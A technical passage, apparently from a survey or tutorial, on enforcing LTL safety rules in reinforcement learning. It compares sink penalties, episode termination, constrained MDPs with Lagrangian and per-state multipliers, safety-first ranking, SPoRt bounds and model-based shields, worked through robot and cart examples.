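*LCRL*'s published update rule computes the target the same way for every transition, including those into the sink. This is correct for time-outs. For violations it is correct only if the estimates for the sink start at 0, but the paper allows them to start at "an arbitrary and finite value". The tool discounts only after positive rewards, and the sink has none, so if all estimates there start at some value v, every update replaces v with v and training never removes the error. Marking the transition into the sink as terminal avoids this.

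The opposite mistake is to treat a time-out as a violation. Suppose the robot reaches the goal, stays for 100 steps and then runs into the step limit. With γ_B = 0.99, each step at the goal pays 0.01, and the correct value of being there is 1. If the program marks the last step as terminal, one update in a hundred has a target of 0.01 with no future reward. With a small learning rate, the estimate settles near

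0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50.

A robot with a real 1% risk of falling at every step would have exactly this value, so the program in effect adds a false hazard at the goal. With the long route closed, the robot waits forever if the sink penalty is above a certain threshold, and the false hazard lowers that threshold from 9 to about 4.5.

### When falling is the cheapest way out

Designers often add a small penalty for each step so that the robot does not take longer than necessary. If the episode also ends at the sink, this penalty can make a violation score higher than reaching the goal. Suppose that only the ten-step route is open, each step has a penalty of 0.15, the goal gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. Walking to the goal gives a total of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Jumping into the pit at once ends the episode with a total of −0.15, so the best policy is to jump.

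Ending an episode sets the value of everything afterwards to 0, so ending it is the best choice when all the alternatives are negative. The rewards described earlier for accepting states are never negative, so on their own they do not create this incentive. In *LCRL*'s version for neural networks, steps without progress can give a tiny positive reward, which if anything favours staying in the episode.

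A sink penalty c lowers the total for jumping to −0.15 − c, so walking is better if c exceeds 0.35. In general, if the route takes n steps and each costs k, the penalty has to exceed

(n − 1)k − 1.

For a route of 100 steps at the same step cost, that is 13.85. The designer could also lower the step cost. On the ten-step route, any step cost below about 0.11 removes the incentive without a penalty.

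If the robot can't reach the goal, it can only wait or jump. Without discounting, the step costs of waiting forever add up without limit, so no finite penalty will stop the robot from jumping. With a step cost of 0.15 and γ = 0.99, they total 15, so a penalty above 14.85 is enough. The penalty must be this large, even though the step cost is small compared with a goal worth 1, because jumping ends the episode and avoids all later step costs.

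### Ending the episode at the goal

Many programs also end the episode when the robot reaches the goal. The automaton then reads no further labels, so a violation after arrival has no effect on training. This changes the task from G safe ∧ F goal to the reach-avoid formula safe U goal, except that the arrival step itself may also have to be safe. To require safety on arrival, the program should end the episode when the automaton enters "goal seen", not merely when the label contains "goal".

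The satisfaction probability of the original formula is the chance of arriving safely multiplied by the chance of staying safe from then on. Ending episodes at the goal leaves out the second factor. In the example of the two charging stations, if episodes end on arrival with a reward of 1, the ramp has a return of γ and the level station 0.6γ. The ramp therefore has the higher return for every discount factor, although the robot always rolls off it later. If episodes continue after arrival, the level station has the higher return when γ_B is close enough to 1.

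The shortcut is harmless if the robot can stay safe with certainty wherever it arrives and does so, for example by docking and switching itself off. A designer can arrange this by giving the label "goal" only to places where a parked robot is safe. If the robot keeps moving after arrival, another problem is that training never covered what it should do there.

Some systems can give a reward only with the reach-avoid version. LTL2Action, for example, gives a reward of 1 when the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied becomes "true". After a safe arrival, G safe ∧ F goal shrinks to G safe, which never becomes "true" however long the robot stays safe, whereas safe U goal becomes "true" on arrival. Abate and colleagues note that this reward restricts LTL2Action to co-safety formulas, which a finite run can satisfy permanently.

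### Do episodes suit rules about infinite runs?

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but episodic training produces only finite ones. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* treats the two as misaligned and argues for the continuing setting, in which the agent learns over a single uninterrupted lifetime. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues raise the practical objection that resets are difficult or impossible in some settings.

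The first objection is weak when the reset happens at a violation. The labels up to that point form a bad prefix, so ending the run there loses no information about whether it satisfies the formula.

Training with time limits is more likely to miss hazards. If a motor overheats only after 5,000 steps at the goal, a robot trained in episodes of 4,000 steps never encounters the danger. Adding an estimate of future value at the time-out does not help, because the estimate depends on states the robot has never visited. A longer limit or more varied start states would expose some of these hazards, but never all of them.

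The proposed alternative also leaves out the formulas of interest here, because both average-reward papers cover only absolute liveness properties, which no finite prefix can violate. A satisfiable formula φ is an absolute liveness property if it is equivalent to F φ. F goal qualifies, since "eventually eventually goal" means the same as "eventually goal", but G safe does not.

The later paper suggests replacing any other formula φ with F φ. For the delivery robot, F(G safe ∧ F goal) requires that from some moment on the robot is always safe and still reaches the goal. The formula allows any finite number of earlier falls. If somebody carries the robot back to the start after each fall, repeated attempts at the short route satisfy this weaker formula with probability 1, just as the long route does. The robot falls 0.11 times on average before it first succeeds. That may be acceptable for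 a toy robot, but the formula no longer requires it to be safe from the start.

These methods also need an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues explain that this lets the agent correct early mistakes. An environment with a pit the agent can't leave doesn't meet this requirement.

The average-reward papers are more useful for traps that exist only in the automaton, such as the sink that follows a premature guess in the yellow-zone task, where the agent can still walk back. They construct reward machines that keep the combined system free of such traps, provided that the environment itself has none. The later paper reports that its method reliably converged in the continuing setting, even where these traps made earlier methods fail, and that its training times were competitive with those of methods that use resets. The same observation suggests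 that a designer who trains in episodes can reset only the automaton after a harmless wrong guess, which takes no effort, and leave the robot where it is.

Episodes also keep the agent practising, which is useful even when no mistake is dangerous. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained an agent to swing a ball into a cup in a simulator, a task in which every mistake is reversible. When trained in one continuous run, the agent did not learn to catch the ball from below the cup. Once it had caught the ball, it got the highest reward by keeping it there, so it stopped practising. A robot rewarded for sitting at its charging station would have the same problem.

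### Learning to return before a fall

Resetting an episode takes only a function call in a simulator, but when a physical robot falls down the stairs, someone has to carry it back up, and learning stops until they do. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening add that most physical systems may break before they have explored anything meaningful, which would make a reset impossible.

Eysenbach and colleagues try to reduce the number of manual resets by training two policies at once. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy learns to bring the agent back to its initial state. The reset policy also has a veto:

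1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The program looks up the reset policy's value estimate for that action. If a successful return pays 1 and everything else pays 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the program does not carry out the action, and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the action and the attempt continues.
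5. When the attempt ends, the reset policy brings the agent back. A person steps in only if it has failed in N successive episodes.

For example, suppose the robot can always drive back from the goal. Once its estimates are accurate, the short route has an estimated 0.9 chance of a return. A threshold of 0.95 would block this route, but a threshold of 0.4 would allow it. Both thresholds would allow the long route.

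In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The simulated robots included an arm that pushes a puck, which it can knock out of reach, and a running "cheetah" that can fall off a cliff. With the puck, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training with a reset after every episode, but eventually reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. With the cheetah, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and ended with a substantially higher reward, perhaps because ordinary training wasted much of its time at the foot of the cliff. Lowering the threshold led to more manual resets in both tasks, which supports the explanation that the early aborts prevented falls.

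Early aborts did not prevent every violation. The veto depends on estimates that the agent has to learn, and early in training these can miss a dangerous state. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train several estimates with different random starting values. The program can abort if any estimate is below the threshold, if their average is, or only if all of them are. They expected the first rule, which is the most cautious, to need the fewest manual resets but to explore poorly.

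Their method treats actions as safe if and only if they are reversible, whereas G safe requires safe to hold at every step. A robot that drives through a flower bed and back has done nothing irreversible, but it may have broken the rule. The method would also count a one-way door into a harmless room as dangerous. If the robot's goal were a charging station that it could not leave, the veto would keep it from getting there. The method therefore assumes that the agent can return from at least one state with the highest reward.

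An automaton could correct part of this mismatch. If the reset policy is rewarded only for returning to the start with the safety automaton still in "safe so far", its estimate becomes the probability of returning without a violation. The drive through the flower bed counts as a failure, because the automaton cannot return to "safe so far" afterwards. The automaton also registers a fall immediately, whereas the original method requests help only after N failed attempts to return. The harmless one-way door would still be classed as dangerous, and the robot would still need experience of falls, or of similar states, before its estimates could predict the next one.

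## Limiting the probability of violation with a constraint

A designer who sets a penalty or ends episodes early controls the robot's risk only indirectly. If the robot is allowed to fall in at most 5% of runs, the designer has to find a penalty that keeps falls within that limit. With a constraint, the designer specifies the limit, and the learning algorithm searches for a penalty that meets it.

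### A cost for entering the sink

In a constrained MDP (CMDP), let J_r(π) be the expected return of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost, and d the limit on that cost. The task is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The unsafe sink provides a suitable cost, which is 1 for the step at which the automaton enters the sink and 0 for every other step. The automaton cannot leave the sink, so a run incurs this cost at most once. Without discounting, the total cost is 1 for a run that breaks the safety rule and 0 for any other run, so the expected cost equals the probability of violation. A limit of 0.05 on the expected cost therefore allows one run in twenty to break the rule.

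If every unsafe step had a cost of 1, the expected cost would not equal the probability of violation. An expected cost of 0.1 could mean that one run in ten has a single unsafe step, or that one run in a hundred has ten.

A cost that depends only on the current state can also favour the wrong policy. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a packet that should travel between two computers without interference. On the first route, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals it with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. If the designer assigns one recurring cost to "received" and another to "stolen", the second route has the lower average cost only if "received" has a higher cost than "stolen". With a cost for entering the sink, the first route has a cost of 1 and the second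 a cost of p, because the automaton keeps a record of the interference.

### Learning the size of the penalty

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty of adjustable size. It uses the function

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. The program alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then it measures the policy's cost and adjusts the price:

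λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. If the robot falls more often than the limit allows, the penalty grows, and if it falls less often, the penalty shrinks.

In the example with two routes and γ = 0.95, the short route has a return of 0.855 and a cost of 0.1, and the long route has a return of 0.599 and a cost of 0. Suppose the limit on the cost is 0.05. A robot that takes the short route with probability p has a cost of 0.1p, so p can be at most 0.5. The return increases with p, so the best choice is p = 0.5, with a return of about 0.73. No deterministic policy does as well, because always taking the short route exceeds the limit and always taking the long route returns only 0.599.

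The multiplier for this solution is about 2.56, slightly below the fixed penalty of 2.7 calculated earlier because the cost here is not discounted. At this value both routes have the same penalised return, so no mixture of them has a higher penalised return than another, as with a fixed penalty.

An algorithm that learns only deterministic policies therefore never settles on one policy. Suppose that λ starts at 0, η is 1, each round has 100 episodes, and the program measures the cost accurately. For the first 52 rounds the robot takes the short route and λ rises by 0.05 per round, until it reaches 2.60. Then the robot switches to the long route, λ drops to 2.55, and the robot switches back. The robot keeps alternating, so its average cost from then on meets the limit, but its policy in any one round is either the short route or the long one. To get the constrained optimum, the program has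 to keep both policies and pick one at random for each episode, or learn a policy that randomises.

The robot also falls about 520 times in those first 52 rounds, twice as often as the limit would allow. The limit applies to the solution of the optimisation problem, so policies during training can exceed it. A smaller step size makes this phase longer. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2019 algorithm, adds the constraint to the reward as a penalty. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) states that, under mild assumptions, this algorithm converges almost surely to a policy that satisfies the constraint, but this result also concerns only the end of training.

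### What "safe in expectation" permits

The optimal policy in the example meets the 5% limit only on average. Half the episodes use the short route, which has a 10% risk, and the other half have no risk. If the robot carries a different passenger each time, every passenger on the short route faces twice the permitted risk.

The expectation also averages over start positions. Suppose a robot starts one episode in twenty at the top of the stairs and always falls from there, even though it could have turned round. If it is safe in all other episodes, its violation probability is 0.05 and it meets the limit. A designer who wants a limit for every start position must impose a separate constraint for each.

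A constraint also does not make the robot as safe as it could be. The long route satisfies G safe ∧ F goal with certainty, but the optimal policy under the limit satisfies it with probability 0.95. This policy violates the specification as often as the limit allows because reaching the goal sooner gives a higher discounted return. With γ = 0.99, the long route already has the higher return, so the constraint has no effect.

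### Discounting the cost

Many CMDP algorithms discount the cost in the same way as the reward. *SPoRt* objects that this limits the expected discounted cost, whereas many applications need to limit the probability that a run violates the rule. With a cost of 1 on first entry into the sink, the expected cost equals this probability without discounting, but can differ greatly from it with discounting.

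Take again the robot with a 0.001 chance of falling at every step, whose violation probability is 1. If a fall at step k has a discounted cost of γᵏ, the expected discounted cost is

0.001γ / (1 − 0.999γ).

| γ | Expected discounted cost | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.909 | 1 |

With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to fall eventually can therefore satisfy a limit of 0.1 on the discounted cost. That cost is close to the robot's risk of falling within the next 100 steps, which is 0.095.

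A discounted cost can still provide a guarantee for a finite number of steps. Any fall within the first T steps adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so the probability of such a fall is at most J_c/γᵀ. To keep it below 5% for 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the designer can set the limit at 0.05 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.018. For 1,000 steps the limit would have to be about 0.000002, which is too small to measure in practice. Leaving the cost undiscounted is simpler, at least in training with episodes, where the total cannot exceed 1.

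Discounting can also make policies with different violation probabilities look equivalent. Suppose the long route is closed, γ is 0.95, and the robot tosses a coin once, at the start. It takes the short route on heads and waits forever on tails. Its violation probability is 0.05 and its discounted cost is 0.0475. A robot with no memory of the coin toss could instead leave by the short route with probability 1/21 at each step. It would have exactly the same discounted cost and return, but it would always leave eventually, so its violation probability would be 0.1.

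This is an instance of a standard MDP theorem that Zeitler and colleagues cite. For any policy, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same expected discounted reward for every reward function. A designer can therefore ignore memory in a discounted CMDP. If the violation probability is undiscounted, however, the robot may have to remember an earlier random choice.

### Safety first, without a numerical limit

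Choosing the limit is itself difficult. A limit of 0 requires a violation probability of 0, with or without discounting. If every policy carries some risk, no policy meets this limit and the multiplier keeps growing. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the choice by ranking the objectives, which in effect sets the limit to the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve.

Their algorithm learns three value estimates for every action in every product state: one for the safety rule, one for the rest of the LTL task and one for the ordinary reward. The safety estimate comes from a small reward for each step in an accepting state of the safety automaton. At each state, the program then makes its choice as follows:

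1. It keeps only the actions whose safety estimate is within a tolerance τ of the best.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions whose estimate for the LTL task is close to the best.
3. It usually takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward, and occasionally a random one of the remaining actions.

The last step includes random choices because an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it waits at the start, and the task requires it to reach the goal eventually. Waiting one step longer always increases the return, but waiting forever fails the task. With γ = 0.95, the return can get arbitrarily close to 20 without reaching it. A robot that leaves after 104 steps is within 0.1 of this value. More generally, Zeitler and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies an LTL constraint with probability 1, then for any chosen error, some such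 policy comes within that error of the best return, using finite memory and no randomness. For a pure safety constraint, an optimal policy does exist, and it needs neither memory nor randomness.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the ranking in a 5 × 6 grid where the robot accidentally moves sideways in a fifth of its steps. The safety rule forbids it from being in a marked cell at two consecutive steps. One path to the right-hand side goes through this cell. It lets the robot complete the task with certainty but breaks the safety rule with probability 0.2. The other path never breaks the rule, but the robot gets stuck on the way with probability 0.36. With a single combined formula, the path through the marked cell is better, because it satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 instead of 0.64. The ranking puts the other path first, and the algorithm learned to take it. A CMDP that maximises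 the probability of satisfying the combined formula, while limiting the probability of violation to 0.1, would use each path half the time.

The proof that the algorithm converges to such a policy requires τ and the other parameters to be sufficiently small. In the experiment, τ fell from 0.5 to 0.05. At 0.05, the program would still treat an action with a 4% risk as equivalent to a safe one, and it could do so repeatedly. A robot that took five such actions would have an 18% chance of breaking the rule.

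The ranking applies only to the learned policy. The agent trained for about 131,000 episodes, during which it sometimes chose random actions that were not restricted to safe ones. It did this half the time at first and 0.5% of the time by the end.

### Making the whole formula the constraint

Voloshin and colleagues (2022) use a different constraint: the policy must satisfy the LTL formula with the highest possible probability. Among the policies that do, they look for the one with the lowest cost, such as time or energy. They argue that CMDPs limit violations only in expectation, and that the thresholds in CMDPs are hard to set and interpret.

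For the robot with two routes, this rule selects the long route for any discount factor, because only that route satisfies the formula with certainty. If the long route is closed, it selects the short route despite the 10% risk, whereas the ranking by Bozkurt and colleagues makes the robot wait forever.

The algorithm, LTL Constrained Planning, works on a finite product MDP in four stages:

1. It samples every action in every state often enough to find out which transitions are possible.
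2. It finds the accepting end components, which are sets of states where the robot can stay forever and keep visiting an accepting state, provided it avoids certain actions.
3. For each of these components, it computes a cheap policy that stays inside, and adds a small amount of randomness so that the robot keeps returning to an accepting state.
4. It computes the cheapest way to reach the components from the start with the highest possible probability.

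The method requires a simulator that can sample any action in any state, a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and costs that are always positive. Under these assumptions, Voloshin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the returned policy's satisfaction probability is within a chosen error of the best, and its cost is within another chosen error of the lowest. The lower bound is the kind of outside knowledge that Yang and colleagues' impossibility result makes necessary.

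The main term in the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error in the satisfaction probability, so halving ε multiplies this term by 16. In practice the method needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. In a game of Pacman where the agent had to collect food and always avoid a ghost, the theoretical requirement was about 350 samples per state and action for finding the end components alone, but the algorithm found a good policy with 11. Its probability of satisfying the formula approached 1 much faster than that of a Q-learning method, with or without hand-designed extra rewards, although the runs lasted at most 100 steps.

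Zeitler and colleagues object that the algorithm does not necessarily find a policy that satisfies a constraint with probability 1, even if one exists, because its guarantee allows a small error. They also consider its assumptions very strong. The guarantee covers only the returned policy, not the actions taken during learning. Stage 1 samples every action in every state, including the step into the pit, so the method suits a simulator but not learning on a physical robot.

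### Learning the worst moment of a run

A sum of future costs is hard to predict, and a designer who wants no violations only needs to know whether the run will be unsafe at least once. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) therefore replace the sum with a minimum in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*. They define a safety signal that is positive while the robot is safe and negative when it breaks a rule, and they require the expected minimum of this signal over the rest of the run to stay above a limit.

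To derive the rules from the automaton, the program first marks all states with no path to an accepting state, including dead ends that a search for sink components can miss. For every other state q, it collects the labels that lead into the marked states and requires the robot to avoid them while the automaton is in q. For G safe ∧ F goal, the rule requires "safe" to hold in both "waiting" and "goal seen". For the ordering task ¬b U a, the rule forbids b at first and no longer applies once the robot has visited a. The constraint changes as the task progresses, but it treats a harmless ordering mistake as a safety violation.

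The agent learns one value function for reward and another, Q_c, for safety. At each state it takes the action with the highest reward value among those whose safety value is above the limit. The target for the safety value is

γ_c min(c, Q_c(next)) + (1 − γ_c)c,

where c is the current safety signal and Q_c(next) is the estimate for the next state and action. With γ_c below 1, the target gives extra weight to the present, so distant dangers count for less. The program gradually raises γ_c towards 1, where the target becomes the true minimum. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges if the product is finite and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates.

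They recommend a limit of 0 for all tasks and state that the converged policy never incurs a cost if this is possible. This may not hold in a random environment, because the constraint only limits an expectation. Suppose the signal is +1 in safe states and −1 after a fall. The short route then has an expected minimum of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a limit of 0 allows it, as it would any route with a risk below one half. To keep the risk below 5%, the limit would have to be 0.9.

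The experiments compare the method with two others that handle safety in the ways the previous sections describe. One uses a reward machine and ends the episode when the automaton enters a non-accepting sink. The other, the Logical Options Framework, trains a separate policy for each subgoal and penalizes each unsafe step by 1,000. The table gives the range of success rates across three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant".

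| Task | Constrained Q-learning | Penalty of 1,000 | Ending the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in sequence | 84–100% | 91–99% | 0–1% |
| Two goals in any order | 93–99% | 76–100% | 0–61% |
| One goal, one unsafe region | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Two goals, region unsafe until the first | 60–98% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Endless loop, one unsafe region | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty method usually reached the goals when there was no unsafe region and almost always failed when there was one. The method that ended episodes did badly even without an unsafe region, so its failures are weak evidence of how it handles safety.

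Manganaris and colleagues also tested their algorithm with an ordinary sum of discounted costs in place of the minimum. The success rate on tasks with unsafe regions dropped from 75% to 5%, even with the best of the cost limits they tried (0, 10, 40 and 60). This favours the minimum over a sum of costs, but those limits were not probabilities, so the test does not cover a single cost of 1 on entering the sink. The algorithm also relied on a technique that treats whatever the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Without it, the average success rate dropped from 92% to 13%.

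During training the robot follows its current policy with occasional random actions, and nothing limits how often it enters unsafe regions. The method therefore restricts violations only in the learned policy. The researchers trained a policy in simulation and then ran it successfully on a real robot arm in a cabinet whose shape matched the simulated one exactly.

### A separate multiplier for every state

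A single multiplier can control only an average. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) uses a neural network to compute a multiplier λ(s) for each state s, so the penalty for danger can differ between the top of the stairs and the middle of a room. The safety function h is positive in unsafe states, and the constraint requires its maximum over the rest of the run to be at most 0 from every start state where some policy can achieve this. Where no policy can, the objective is to make the worst violation as small as possible.

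The agent learns a single policy for many LTL formulas. In training, it receives random subgoals, each with a label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. At test time, the program searches the automaton of a new formula for paths to an accepting cycle. Each subgoal is then to reach the next label on one of these paths while avoiding labels that lead off all of them. If several subgoals are possible, the agent picks the one with the highest value of V_r(s) − λ(s)V_h(s), where V_r and V_h are the learned reward and safety values. If the agent takes too long to reach a subgoal, it switches to another but continues to avoid the same labels.

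Guo and colleagues report success and violation rates separately, so a run that times out does not count as a violation. On the longer finite tasks in ZoneEnv, their agent succeeded in 98% of runs and violated the formula in 1%, compared with 87% and 3% for DeepLTL. The difference in violation rates was larger on three endless tasks, where a run counts as a violation if the robot enters a forbidden zone. Their agent did so in 7%, 3% and 3% of runs, and DeepLTL in 39%, 38% and 13%. These episodes were ten times as long as those in training but still finite, so the figures do not give the violation probability of an infinite run.

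The constraint may not explain the whole difference, because the agent also merges its sensor readings for all forbidden zones into one and so does not have to learn to avoid each colour separately. The agent pursues one subgoal at a time and can reach a dead end that better planning would have avoided. Training episodes end when the agent touches something it should avoid, but the method sets no limit on how many episodes end this way. Its low violation rates were measured on the final policy and are not a proven bound.

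### A bound that also holds during training

*SPoRt* limits the violation probability of every policy that the robot uses while it learns a new task. It starts from a fairly safe base policy and first measures how safe that policy is. If N independent runs contain no violation, the base policy's violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. For example, 10,000 runs without a violation show that the probability is at most 0.16%, with a one-in-ten-million chance of error. A similar formula applies when some runs contain violations.

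The method then restricts how far the new policy can move away from the base policy. No action may become more than α times as likely as before in any state. The environment's transition probabilities stay the same, so a run of T steps can become at most αᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the runs that violate the rule gives

violation probability of the new policy ≤ ε_base αᵀ,

where ε_base is the bound for the base policy. The program does not need to know which actions are dangerous.

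Suppose the base policy takes the short route 5% of the time and the long one otherwise, so its violation probability is 0.005. If the robot chooses only once, α = 10 lets it take the short route up to half the time, with a violation probability of at most 0.05. Taking the short route half the time is the constrained optimum from before, and here the bound is exact. With a choice at each of ten steps and the same α, the bound would be far above 1 and so useless.

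During training, the learning algorithm proposes a policy, and the program replaces it with the closest one that satisfies the ratio. The robot acts only on the replacement. Unlike a shield, the program changes the probabilities of actions without checking whether a particular action is safe.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. The measured bound on the base policy's probability of violation was 0.9%. To keep the new policy's probability below 5%, α can be at most about 1.085, which means that no action can become more than 8.5% more likely. For episodes of 100 steps, the limit on this increase would be 1.7%. At α = 1.12, the guaranteed bound was 10%, and the robot reached the goal only 2% faster than before.

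The risk was much lower than the guaranteed bound. At α = 1.25 the guaranteed bound was already close to 100%, while a bound calculated from 1,000 test runs was about 2.5%. For policies trained with the restriction in place, the test-run bound was the same even at α = 100, and the robot was 14% faster. But a designer can calculate the test-run bound only after running the policy, which is too late to prevent violations during training.

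The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so 1,000 training episodes with a bound of 5% can still lead to about 50 violations. It covers only episodes of a fixed length, whereas G safe requires safety forever. In the experiment, a missed deadline counted as a violation too, because the rule included reaching the goal in time. The method also needs a base policy, which the robot in the experiment learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a limit on violations. The robot then used this policy for about 10,000 test runs to measure its risk.

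## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A cart rolls towards the top of a staircase at speed 3. At each step it can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, up to a maximum of 3. It then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. With three free cells before the stairs, it can stop in time: it brakes to speed 2 and moves two cells, brakes to speed 1 and moves one, and then brakes to a stop at the edge. With only two free cells, the same braking takes it over the edge at the second step. In that case, the cart can no longer avoid a violation when it starts to brake, even though every label so far contains "safe" and the automaton has not detected a violation.

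The cart is in a doomed state. Penalties, resets and costs apply when it enters the unsafe sink, which is two steps too late. To build a shield, a program works backwards from the sink before training begins, using a model of the environment to find every doomed state. During training, the shield blocks any action that could lead into one.

### Working backwards from the sink

The standard computation starts with all states in which no violation has occurred and repeatedly removes those from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set:

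W₀ = all states outside the unsafe sink

Wₖ₊₁ = all states in Wₖ with at least one action whose possible successors are all in Wₖ

The sets can only shrink, so with finitely many states the computation ends at a fixed point, where another round removes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region, and the states removed during the computation are the doomed states.

For the cart, a state consists of its speed and the number of free cells ahead. The first round removes the states in which even braking takes the cart over the edge at once. These are speed 2 with no free cells and speed 3 with none or one. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells, a state already removed. The third round removes nothing.

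| Free cells ahead | Speed 0 or 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | winning | doomed (round 1) | doomed (round 1) |
| 1 | winning | winning | doomed (round 1) |
| 2 | winning | winning | doomed (round 2) |
| 3 or more | winning | winning | winning |

The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in W. At speed 2 with five free cells, the cart may brake or keep its speed, but it may not accelerate, because it would then be at speed 3 with two free cells, which is outside W. At speed 3 with three free cells, it may only brake.

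A cart that starts in W always has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps it in W. The cart therefore never breaks the safety rule, whichever action the learning algorithm ranks highest and however little it has learned.

### The safety game

Unlike the cart's motion, most environments are not fully predictable, so Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. They build the game from two automata. The first is a safety automaton like the one described earlier, which records whether the run has broken the rule. The second is an abstraction of the environment, which reads actions and labels and accepts every sequence that the real environment can produce. It may also accept sequences that never occur, so it needs no transition probabilities and can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

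At each turn of the game, the environment chooses a label and the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the run never breaks the safety rule. The winning region contains the states from which the agent can win against every sequence of labels that the abstraction permits.

Suppose braking reduces the cart's speed by 1 when the cart is fully loaded and by 2 when it is empty, and the abstraction doesn't record the load. The game must assume the weaker braking, so the winning region is the same as before. An empty cart at speed 3 could stop within two cells, but the shield never lets it reach that speed with only two cells left.

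Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that, relative to the abstraction, it interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would make a later violation possible whatever the agent did next. It may therefore block actions that are safe in the real environment.

The correctness result also depends on the abstraction. If the environment produces a sequence that the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won. For example, the abstraction may exclude a patch of oil on which the brakes have no effect. If the cart hits one, the shield treats every action as safe from then on and no longer protects the cart. A better design would stop the cart or raise an alarm at that point.

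One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

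### Offering actions or correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The replacement raises the question of what to tell the learner. Suppose the cart, at speed 2 with five free cells, tries to accelerate, and the shield makes it keep its speed instead. The learner updates its estimate for keeping the speed with the reward that follows. For the action it proposed, Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options:

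- The learner assigns a negative reward to accelerating, so it learns to avoid the action without ever having crashed.
- The learner assigns the same reward to accelerating as to keeping the speed. It may then go on proposing to accelerate, because in its experience doing so has the same result.

In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because a policy learned under the first option may still contain unsafe actions and one learned under the second may depend on being corrected.

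The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. If the first two are unsafe, the agent can update three estimates after a single step. Standard convergence proofs still apply because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP. This requires that the agent observe the shield's state and that, when the agent proposes no safe action, the shield choose the replacement by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities.

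Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings. Synthesis took at most two seconds for the grid worlds, the car and the water tank.

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One of them also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two consecutive steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only agents without a shield received negative rewards, and shielded agents tended to learn faster.
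- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training. With one it never crashed.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not while it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged.
- For the water tank, agents with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

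In the world with the opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties learned a worse path. Penalising corrected actions can therefore lead to a worse path even when the shield prevents every accident. The grid-world shields used a precise abstraction, so those experiments do not test what happens when the model is wrong.

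### Safe, but still at the start

For the robot with two routes, the winning region of G safe contains every state except the pit. The short route can lead to the pit, so the shield blocks it at the start. The shield allows the long route, but it also allows the robot to wait forever, because it enforces G safe and does not enforce F goal.

The reward has to motivate the robot to reach the goal. With γ = 0.95 and no shield, the robot prefers the short route. If the shield blocks that route, the robot takes the long one, because waiting returns 0. It needs neither a sink penalty nor a discount factor closer to 1. If the long route is closed, the shield allows the robot only to wait, as it would under the safety-first ranking by Bozkurt and colleagues. The shield would let the robot go through a one-way door into a harmless room from which it can never reach the goal.

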